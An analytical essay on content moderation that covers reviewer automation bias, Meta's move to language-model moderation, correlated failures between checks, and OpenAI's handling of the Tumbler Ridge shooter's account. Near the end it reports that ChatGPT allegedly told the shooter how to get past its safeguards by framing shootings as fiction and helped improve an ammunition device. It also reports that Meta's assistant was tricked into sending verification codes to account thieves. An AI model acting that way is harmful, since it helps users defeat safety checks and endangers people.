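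A platform could measure how time limits affect reviewers' accuracy by randomly assigning reviewers to different limits and having experts recheck the decisions without knowing which limit applied.

### When reviewers see a model's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms from earlier research in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

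In a moderation experiment on toxic posts, *BiasX* (2023) gave workers explanations of the prejudice a statement implied. Correct explanations written by people raised their accuracy by about seven percentage points on subtly toxic statements, and by nearly eight on harmless statements that were hard to judge.

A model's explanations worked less well. On the subtly toxic statements, only 60% of the explanations were correct, and workers who read them were right 56.4% of the time. The reported differences imply that workers without explanations were right about 57% of the time. So workers with explanations did no better than workers alone and slightly worse than the model. Reading an explanation also took an extra four or five seconds, which is a lot for someone who has 10 to 30 seconds per decision.

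People can also fail to use good advice. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people recruited online to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings, and answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of a much wider group of raters. With only that recommendation, participants were right 49.8% of the time.

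Adding the direct verdict of a model trained for the task left accuracy at 48.2%, even though the verdict contained more useful information than any other help in the experiment. Pointing out specific cues that the original recommendation had overlooked raised accuracy to 60.9%. The participants were not professional moderators, and all of them received some advice, so the experiment doesn't show how a verdict affects someone who would otherwise decide alone. It does suggest that reviewers may benefit more from having overlooked cues pointed out than from being given a verdict.

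Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that, across many kinds of task, human-AI pairs do worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) adds that pairs are more likely to succeed when the person is better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only part of it.

There are clear exceptions outside moderation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal requirements had been met in lawsuits where one side hadn't responded. Unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement, but people with its help generally did better than both and caught most of its mistakes. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), annotators who corrected boxes that software had drawn around faces in videos were more accurate than the software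 or people working alone, and faster than people alone.

These tasks probably suit a reviewer working with a model because the evidence needed to catch a mistake is on the screen. For example, the reviewer can check whether a box surrounds a face by looking at the image. But whether a message is a threat or a joke between friends may depend on a conversation the reviewer can't see, which makes the model's classification hard to check.

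Reviewers sometimes reject a model altogether. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a trial of a toxicity model on a Reddit community, where the volunteer moderators asked the researchers to shut it off because it raised too many false alarms. A paid reviewer with a quota is unlikely to have that option and may start dismissing the alarms, including the correct ones.

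Explanations and confidence scores don't reliably prevent over-reliance on the model, and *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that they can increase it. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's advice can reduce over-reliance, but it takes more time. A platform could also hide the model's verdict in a random sample of cases. Comparing those decisions with the rest would show how accurate reviewers are alone and how much the model influences them.

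### Does a human in the loop make a pipeline safe?

Companies and regulators often treat human review as a safeguard in itself. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. Reviewers see the cases that software gets wrong.
2. They have the time and context to judge those cases.
3. They judge independently of the model.
4. They have the power to act on what they conclude.

Reviewers can be relied on to correct the software's mistakes only if all four conditions hold. If each condition held for 80% of harmful cases, independently of the others, reviewers would correct the mistake in about 41% of those cases.

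Reviewers often don't see the relevant cases. They can't restore an innocent post that software deletes automatically unless the user appeals, and they can't remove a violating post that nobody flags, so improving the reviewers would not correct these errors.

Reviewers have enough time and context for many routine cases, but not for some of the most dangerous ones. A veiled threat may take much longer than 50 seconds to understand. Reviewers can escalate such cases to specialists, but the first reviewer has to recognise that the case is difficult.

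Reviewers can be more or less independent of the model. Suppose users report 100 real threats and a model wrongly rates 20 of them harmless. A reviewer who recognises nine threats in ten and ignores the model's ratings would catch 18 of the 20. If the same reviewer accepted the model's rating without checking in half of all cases, they would catch nine. The true figures would probably be lower, because threats that a model misses are often hard for people to recognise too.

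A second reviewer can help, provided they don't see the first one's decision. *Venire* (2024) reports that volunteer moderators disagree at "modest, but concerning rates", but a shortage of resources usually leaves each decision to one person. The paper presents a system that predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about and sends those to a panel, so the extra work goes to a small number of hard cases. A panel wouldn't correct a mistake that all the moderators share.

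Reviewers have the least power to act when the problem is a rule or a business decision. A reviewer can remove a fake job advertisement if the rules forbid it, but can't change a rule that allows it or lift a limit on how much revenue the company will give up to stop fraud.

Human review can prevent a great deal of harm under the right conditions. If a user reports an explicit threat, a reviewer who knows the language and sees the whole conversation can recognise the threat and escalate it within minutes. The safeguard in this case includes the report, the queue, the information on the screen and the authority to escalate, as well as the reviewer.

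### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. McDonnell Douglas put a baggage handler in this position when it blamed him for the failure of the DC-10's cargo door.

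A reviewer might dismiss a reported threat because the screen showed one message without the conversation, the model had rated it harmless, and they had 50 seconds. The company could truthfully say that a person reviewed the report and made a mistake, but retraining or firing that person would leave the next reviewer with the same screen and time limit.

Reviewers can also be careless, so the concept shouldn't excuse every mistake. One way to tell whether the reviewer or the conditions caused a mistake is to give the case to ten other reviewers under the same conditions. If most of them also dismiss the threat, the conditions are to blame, but if nine recognise it, the original reviewer probably made an avoidable error.

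Outsourcing can diffuse responsibility further. RMIT writes that using contractors in developing countries has allowed technology companies to deny responsibility for poor working conditions. Reviewers are answerable for a decision only if they could have made a different one, so a company can't transfer that responsibility to them just by assigning each case to a named reviewer.

### TikTok's staff cuts

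TikTok has been reducing its moderation staff for two years. It laid off employees in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025, and that August it announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut more trust and safety jobs in Singapore and reportedly in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TikTok didn't tell the newspaper how many jobs it cut in Singapore.

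The company also proposed about 300 job cuts in Dublin that month, largely in trust and safety. In August it began offering redundancy agreements there. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company would create 320 new posts but that about 300 workers would still go overall. Within weeks TikTok was planning further lay-offs in the city, according to *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026). Meta has also been cutting moderation teams in Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the two companies are moving some of the work elsewhere.

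TikTok responds that it is adopting "the latest technological innovations" and that software already does most of the work. According to *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* (Fletcher, 2026), the company also says the restructuring would create new roles. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

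TikTok's 97% figure doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is a share of removals and leaves out both the harmful videos that nobody removed and the innocent ones that reviewers kept. The other 3% of removals amounts to around five million videos a quarter. If software handles the obvious cases, these may include many of the hardest, but TikTok's figure doesn't show how harmful they were or how many people saw them.

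The cuts could still be reasonable. Automation spares people from watching disturbing videos, and if TikTok moved reviewers from clear-cut nudity to ambiguous threats, a smaller team might prevent more harm than a larger one did. The new jobs in Dublin might be for specialists in such threats. Moving work to contractors might also keep the number of reviewers the same while reducing the number of employees.

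A smaller review team may weaken TikTok's moderation in ways that removal counts don't show. With fewer people who know a country's slang and politics, TikTok may be slower to notice new kinds of abuse, and its classifiers will have fewer fresh labels to train on. The effects could take months to appear because the classifiers would still catch the kinds of content they had already learned to recognize. To detect them, TikTok would need people to keep labeling random samples of videos in each language, including videos its software had approved.

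## Language models in the reviewer's place

In 2026 Meta began to give much of its reviewers' work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model can read a written rule alongside a post and judge whether the post breaks it, whereas a traditional moderation classifier learns the rule from thousands of labelled examples. The change works as a large removal test on reviewers, although the outcome also depends on the models that replace them.

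### From March to November

Meta added language models to its moderation pipeline before they replaced any reviewers. In early 2025, it used them to take posts out of review queues when it was sure the posts broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. By December, a language model had outperformed both Meta's automation and its reviewers in a test on celebrity impersonation. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that such models would reduce the need for human review "over the next few years".

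On 19 March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for moderation. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In the announcement, Meta (2026) gave several early test results:

- One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. The scammers were after people's login details.
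- Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- A system that can recognise fake shops reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

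In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the report. Both figures are shares of the work that used to go to people, and software already made most of the other decisions.

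The newspaper also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. It said that in its tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts. They also said that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta denies, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

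In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the change had been a "mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their accounts of thinly staffed teams, including one insider who found that teams they had tried to contact no longer existed. The employees also said that the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users now found it harder to get a wrongful removal corrected. Meta responded with the results of its "latest tests", the same 13% and 10% it had given in June.

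### What happened to users

Meta's own data cover the first months of the change.

| | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | Above 90% | About 91% |
| Precision, Instagram | Above 87% | About 92% |
| Views of nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Views of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Views of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

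Precision didn't fall, as it should have if the models had been much worse than reviewers at leaving innocent posts alone. This is some evidence against a general collapse, at least up to June, but weak evidence about dangerous content, because spam dominates the average. If Facebook acted on 366 million pieces of spam in a quarter, as Meta did in early 2025, and on ten million posts for violence and incitement, a drop in precision on the violent posts from 90% to 60% would lower combined precision by only 0.8 percentage points.

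Precision can also rise because a platform enforces less. Meta's enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half in early 2025, after the company cut back its automated searches for minor violations. The digital rights group SMEX argues that part of this improvement came from taking down fewer posts.

Exposure to nudity fell on Facebook, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta said in March that it had also begun to use AI to measure exposure, and that its next reports would reflect this. Changes in labelling can have large effects on measured exposure. On Instagram, measured exposure to nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, a change about as large as the later fall on Facebook. Meta attributed the apparent increase to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples.

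Exposure to violent content rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram. Meta blames real-world events, which is plausible, but reviewers might have handled those events better or worse than the models did. Meta also made changes beyond its use of reviewers, including cutting 8,000 jobs in May, some of them in its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

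A cleaner test would leave a random tenth of review requests with human reviewers. Meta could then compare how many users saw violating posts in each group, and have experts recheck both sets of decisions without knowing whether a person or a model made them.

### The argument for substitution

Replacing reviewers with language models should reduce harm if the models make fewer mistakes on average, the tests resemble the posts the models handle in use, each mistake does no more damage than a reviewer's, and the other safeguards still catch what the models miss.

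Speed and capacity could strengthen the case for language models. In the earlier four-factor example, finding 10% more of the violations under review would raise the share of harmful exposure prevented only from 21.6% to 23.8%. A model with no better judgment than the reviewers would raise it to 72% if it checked every post and acted immediately. Meta's published comparison with reviewers covers accuracy, which produces the smaller gain in this example.

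Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. On the most natural reading of Meta's figures, models would remove 990 violating posts and 87 innocent ones, raising precision from 90% to 92%. That improvement is modest, and it may not apply to every rule. If a quarter of the reviewers' mistakes were in areas like sexual solicitation, where the model made 60% fewer, then a 13% overall reduction would mean that the models made slightly more mistakes than people in all other areas combined.

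The result also depends on which reviewers the models were compared with. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. That is a demanding standard, but if those reviewers also have less than a minute per post, a model's better performance may be due as much to the time limit as to the reviewers' ability.

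A model that takes over an existing review queue receives roughly the same posts as the reviewers did, so testing it on a sample from that queue should give a fair idea of how it will perform. The test is a poorer guide if Meta uses the model to check all posts, because violations are much rarer among them than in a queue, so the model's precision would be lower.

Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and support, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. A good test result for one model is only weak evidence about another, so the new model needs its own test.

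Scammers can also submit variations of an ad until one gets through, and wording that fools the model will probably keep working until Meta notices. A thousand reviewers are less predictable. However, Meta monitors its models after launch and can correct a model everywhere at once, which is much faster than retraining a thousand people.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. This could help people whose languages had no reviewers at all. But the figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language, and the employees' complaints about nuance were mostly about languages other than English. An average weighted by volume would hide poor results in languages with little content.

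A model can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers and still do more harm. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, of which 98 cause one unit of harm each and two cause 100 each, for a total of 298. If a model makes 83 of the minor mistakes and four of the serious ones, the total is 483. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes but does 62% more harm. Meta's figures don't separate mistakes by severity, so we can't rule this out.

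A language model may do better than a human reviewer in some cases and worse in others. It can connect facts that look harmless separately. In one of Meta's tests, a model detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. But a model without information about the people involved may mistake a veiled threat for a joke, though a hurried reviewer could miss the threat too.

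Software mistakes can also come in bursts. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals across Meta's platforms. Meta didn't say that a language model was responsible, but the episode shows that a fault in shared software can affect posts across whole platforms, while a reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only the posts in one queue.

Meta's decision to keep people in charge of police reports and appeals against account bans limits the damage from some serious mistakes. It doesn't help when the model classifies a serious case as minor, because a threat classified that way never reaches the person who would call the police.

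Meta says that experts will still write the rules, evaluate the models and measure their performance. The layoffs and the employees' accounts suggest that some of those people have gone too. The employees were in a position to know that teams had disappeared, but they were anonymous and may have feared for their own jobs, and their accounts can't show how common the problems are.

The support system is another check because users can report posts or learn how to appeal through Meta's AI assistant. In 2026, thieves broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to send verification codes to a different email address, according to Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta has fixed the flaw. The incident shows that a system meant to help users recover from mistakes can also cause them, though it isn't evidence of how well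 the models judge posts.

### When two checks miss the same posts

Even if every check still exists, a second check adds little when it fails on the same posts as the first. Suppose one model screens posts and another reviews the posts that users report. A reported threat stays up only if both models miss it. If each model misses 10% of threats and their misses are independent, 1% of threats get past both.

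Let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss exactly the same threats. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The first term is the probability that both checks miss if they are independent. The second is the covariance, the extra probability of a joint miss due to correlation. It equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability *a* is √(*a*(1−*a*)). When both miss rates equal *p*, the formula simplifies to *p*² + ρ*p*(1−*p*). For a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

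| Correlation | Threats both checks miss | Chance that the second check misses a threat the first one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Replacing the second check with a more accurate one can therefore increase the share of threats that both checks miss. Suppose the first check and a human reviewer each miss 20% of threats, and their misses have a correlation of 0.1. Together they miss 5.6%. A model that finds 10% more threats than the reviewer misses 12%, but if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's, together they miss 8.9%. The model does worse than the reviewer as a second check once that correlation exceeds about 0.25.

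Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online. A model trained this way can be more accurate than the individual reviewers. If three reviewers each make random mistakes on 10% of posts, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%, and a model trained on many decisions can approximate such a vote. This training can't correct a mistake that most reviewers make, such as missing threats in slang they don't know.

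This also affects the 13% figure, because Meta measures precision against labels from people. If Meta tests its model against similar labels, the model scores better when it avoids individual reviewers' slips, but the tests don't detect mistakes it shares with the people who wrote the labels. Training on appeals should correct some of these shared mistakes. It probably corrects more wrongful removals than wrongful decisions to leave posts up, because people are more likely to contest the removal of their own post than a decision to keep somebody else's.

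Using one model at several stages creates a more direct correlation between them. Meta has used language models to clear posts from queues, decide review requests and help users with reports and appeals, and it now also uses AI to measure exposure. Moderation and support were both due to move to Muse Spark. If the same model received the same post with the same instructions at two stages, the correlation would be close to 1 and the second stage would add almost nothing. Different instructions, further training or more context, such as the rest of the conversation, could lower the correlation.

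Using a language model for measurement calls for particular caution. If 0.10% of views are of violating posts and the model that labels the sample misses a fifth of them, the platform will report 0.08%. When the same model also runs enforcement, the violating posts it leaves up are disproportionately ones it can't recognise, so the error could be much larger. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues also label samples with a language model, but they check it against a "gold set" of items with trusted labels. This check reveals the model's errors only if whoever labels the gold set doesn't make the same ones.

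A platform can measure the correlation directly by running, for example, 1,000 known threats through both stages and counting how many both miss. If each stage misses 10% of them, the platform should find about 10 joint misses when the stages are independent and about 55 when the correlation is 0.5. The threats need to come from sources other than the models' own detections, such as police referrals or reports from local organisations.

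### Teaching a model when to ask a person

The remaining reviewers can do the most good if they receive the cases that the model would get wrong. A model's own confidence is an imperfect guide to its mistakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second, much simpler model could predict them. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company that classifies online content for advertisers.

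The language model had to give one of four numbered answers: the content violates the rule, it doesn't, the evidence is inconclusive, or the rule doesn't settle the case. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the confidence the model reported on a scale from 0 to 100. They then trained the simpler model on labelled examples to estimate from these signals how likely the answer was to be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a person decides the case.

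Cases marked "inconclusive" because evidence is missing could go to a senior reviewer who can look for more context, and those marked "inconclusive" because a rule is unclear could go to the policy staff who can rewrite it.

Bachar and colleagues tried this with older models on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, it reduced the study's cost measure for all seven models tested, compared with simpler ways of using a model's confidence. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on about 900 answers, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of mistakes caught are calculated from the published scores.

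| | Always trust the model | Best simple measure | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to a person | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 150 | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Cost according to the study | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Recalculated cost (one uncaught mistake = 1) | 150 | 245 | 140 |

The learned rule sent fewer than half as many cases to people and caught nearly as many mistakes. But the saving in dollars is misleading, because of how the study calculates cost:

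$$C = c_m\,M_{\text{trusted}} + (c_r - c_m)\,M_{\text{sent}} + c_r\,R_{\text{sent}}$$

Here *c*ₘ is the cost of an uncaught mistake and *c*ᵣ the cost of a review. *M* is the number of wrong answers and *R* the number of right ones, either trusted or sent to a person. The formula counts the saving from a caught mistake twice, because the first term already leaves that mistake out and the second subtracts its cost again. In the last row of the table, each saving is counted once, under the study's assumption that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake and the added assumption that the reviewer is always right. The learned rule still costs far less than the simple measure, but only about 7% less than trusting the model every time.

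That assumption about cost suits a business that loses customers when it makes mistakes. The harm from a missed death threat far outweighs the cost of a review. Once a mistake counts for more than about 15 reviews, the simple measure in the table does better than the learned rule, because it catches 12 more mistakes. A platform could then set the learned rule to send more cases to people, and the rule would probably do better than the simple measure again, since it ranked GPT-4o mini's mistakes better overall.

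Results on video were uneven. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the learned rule sent only 20 videos to human reviewers and caught 8 of 45 mistakes, while the best simple measure caught more than half. The study still recorded a lower cost for the learned rule. For two of the open models, the rule reduced the cost little or not at all. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, because it made them more confident without making their confidence more reliable.

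Real queues may be harder because mistakes may be rarer. In the text test, one answer in six was wrong, and about 71% of the cases that the learned rule sent to people were mistakes. If only 2% of answers were wrong, and the rule still sent people the same fractions of right and wrong answers, that share would fall to about 20%. Reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct decisions, and might start to approve decisions without looking closely.

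A learned rule is also least likely to find the mistakes that people and models share. If past reviewers all misread a code word, the language model may be confident in the wrong answer, and the rule's training labels may contain the same error. A platform therefore also needs to send human reviewers a random sample of the cases in which the model is confident.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

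The Oversight Board, a group of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has supported the change with conditions. In March, its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded to Meta's announcement with *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expected that language models could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, find violations that people have no time to look for, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. The models could also spare reviewers some of the worst material.

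The co-chairs worried about sarcasm, humour and coded language, and about bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). They doubted whether safeguards could keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They asked for independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance, and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would help settle whether the 13% average hides serious failures.

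The Oversight Board (2024) argued in a paper on automation that companies should build human rights into these tools early, because systems already operating at a massive scale are very hard to overhaul. By the time the Board opened its inquiry into language models on 1 October 2026, Meta's models had for months been handling about half of the review requests that used to go to humans.

The inquiry is meant to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on six subjects:

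- how language models compare with existing systems of classifiers and reviewers
- how to design such systems, including which cases should go to people
- how to let models use context without introducing bias or hallucinations
- how well they handle images, video, audio and languages with little data
- what to tell users about automated decisions, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit the models

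The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to answer the first question better than any other outside body, but confidentiality could prevent others from checking its answer. Measuring how often Meta's models and its remaining reviewers miss the same posts would be a useful test for the last question.

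## Written rules and the decision to act

Reviewers and language models both apply rules that someone else wrote. A rule specifies what counts as a violation, how much evidence is enough, and what the platform does in response. For example, a rule against threats might cover any stated intention to hurt a real person, require a reviewer to think the threat is probably serious, and have the platform remove the post and give the account a strike.

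A pipeline can fail because of its rules, the certainty it requires before acting, or its response. Most of the scams that Singapore's police reported to Meta fell outside Meta's definition of a violation. Meta's software flagged many other advertisers for suspected fraud but didn't reach the 95% certainty required for a ban. A pipeline can also have ample evidence of a violation and still respond in a way that doesn't prevent the harm.

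Platforms usually want more evidence before they take more drastic action. For example, a company might close an account over a clear violation but call the police only if someone seems to be in danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

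OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reports that she had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack. Staff concluded that the account broke the company's usage policies, and OpenAI closed it. They did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

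About a dozen employees had discussed whether to call the police. Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who decided against it. In The Decoder's account, some employees urged senior management to contact the Canadian authorities, but management refused. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), the employees made the decision themselves.

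After OpenAI's pipeline detected the danger in June 2025, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after the police had released her name.

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

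### How the referral standard changed

Before the attack, OpenAI's published policy was that its staff "may refer" a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

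The wording is nearly the same, except that "may refer" has become "notify". The larger change is that OpenAI now accepts that a conversation can indicate such a risk even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour also help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

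That statement is the best evidence that the criteria mattered, but OpenAI made it after the shooting, when almost any company would have said the same. A fairer test would be to give reviewers old cases, some of which had ended in violence, without telling them which.

O'Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen the criteria before the attack. If it had, it could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned. New rules usually apply only to later cases, which makes sense for spam but not for people who may still be planning violence.

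### The standard or the people applying it

In September 2026, thirty people who had been at the school during the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approves such decisions.

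Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations play any part. Both accounts appear in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), and no court has tested either.

Which changes would help depends on whose account is right. If the plaintiffs are right, the written standard may have been good enough, and the failure was that executives could override the people trained to apply it. New criteria would do little to fix that. If Kwon is right, staff applied the standard honestly and it was too strict, so giving investigators more independence would do little while they still had to use the same test. The staff may also have disagreed about what "imminent" meant, in which case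 the standard was too vague.

### Applying the three tests

The removal test gives an odd result here, because any referral depends on the classifier, yet as far as anyone knows, the attack would have happened even if OpenAI had had no pipeline. Without the classifier, OpenAI would probably never have looked at the account, since a private conversation has no other users to report it. But the classifier and the reviewers led only to a ban, which Van Rootselaar got around by opening another account.

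For the sensitivity test, the chance that a pipeline like this prevents a planned attack is roughly

$$P = f \times r \times e$$

Here *f* is the chance that the pipeline flags the attacker and a person reviews the case, *r* is the chance that the company then tells the police, and *e* is the chance that the police prevent the attack once they know. In June 2025, *f* was 1 and *r* was 0, so *P* was 0. *P* would still have been 0 with a better classifier. If O'Leary is right, looser criteria would have raised *r* to 1, and *P* would then have equalled *e*, which nobody knows.

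This applies to one account at one time. Detecting the second account would have given OpenAI another chance to refer her, possibly under the looser criteria. Across all potential attackers, *f* may well be the smaller number, because nobody can count the users who plan violence without ever triggering the software. OpenAI has promised Canada that it will periodically reassess both its detection thresholds and its referral criteria.

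Incident attribution identifies too many possible causes. A referral in June might have prevented the attack, as might better detection of returning users. The chatbot's replies may also have contributed. According to The Canadian Press, two Mother Jones articles reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had helped her improve an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

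Other institutions also had chances to intervene. CP24 reports that police had been in contact with her several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI asked the California court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that they involved the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (quoted in Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The argument was about where to hold the trial, but it also lists places outside OpenAI where someone might have intervened.

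The sensitivity test is the most useful of the three here. It points to the decision to refer, provided the police could have acted on the information.

### The case for a high bar

Attackers are extremely rare among a chatbot's users. Suppose that 500 million people use one, that 50 of them will attack someone within a year, and that the company refers 40 of those 50 to the police, along with one in 100,000 of the rest. The police would receive about 5,000 reports on people who would not have hurt anyone, or 125 for every real attacker reported. Many of the 5,000 would be writing fiction or venting anger.

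A mistaken report to the police can bring officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis, and the visit itself can turn dangerous. If users expect this, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have directed to help. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not referring users who are a danger only to themselves. It wanted to "respect people’s privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", in a passage quoted in Osano's *Building the plane while flying it*. Altman has since said it may be "very reasonable" to notify the authorities when a teenager talks seriously about suicide and the parents can't be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*.

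Voluntary referrals also bypass a check that applies when the police request data. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) requires legal process, such as a search warrant, that identifies the account and the period. When OpenAI refers a case voluntarily, its staff decide that the police should read someone's conversations, without needing a judge's approval.

Official interest in these conversations is growing quickly. Stanford CIS (2025) predicted many more government requests for user data than the 71 OpenAI received in the second half of 2024. OpenAI received 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Few of these were emergency requests, and OpenAI doesn't readily disclose data even in emergencies. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for one of ten emergency requests, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

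### The case against it

Whether 125 mistaken reports per attacker are too many depends on how often the police can prevent an attack they hear about. Suppose they can prevent a fraction *e* of these attacks, and an attack is *C* times as bad as a mistaken report. Referrals then do more good than harm as long as the number of innocent people reported per attacker is below *e* × *C*. If *C* is 1,000 and the police can prevent a fifth of the attacks, the limit is 200, so 125 is acceptable. If they can prevent only one in fifty, the limit is 20.

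A ratio of 1,000 to 1 seems low for an attack that kills eight people, which favours a lower bar. But *e* isn't fixed, because the police have less time for each report as they get more of them, just as reviewers have less time per post when the queue grows.

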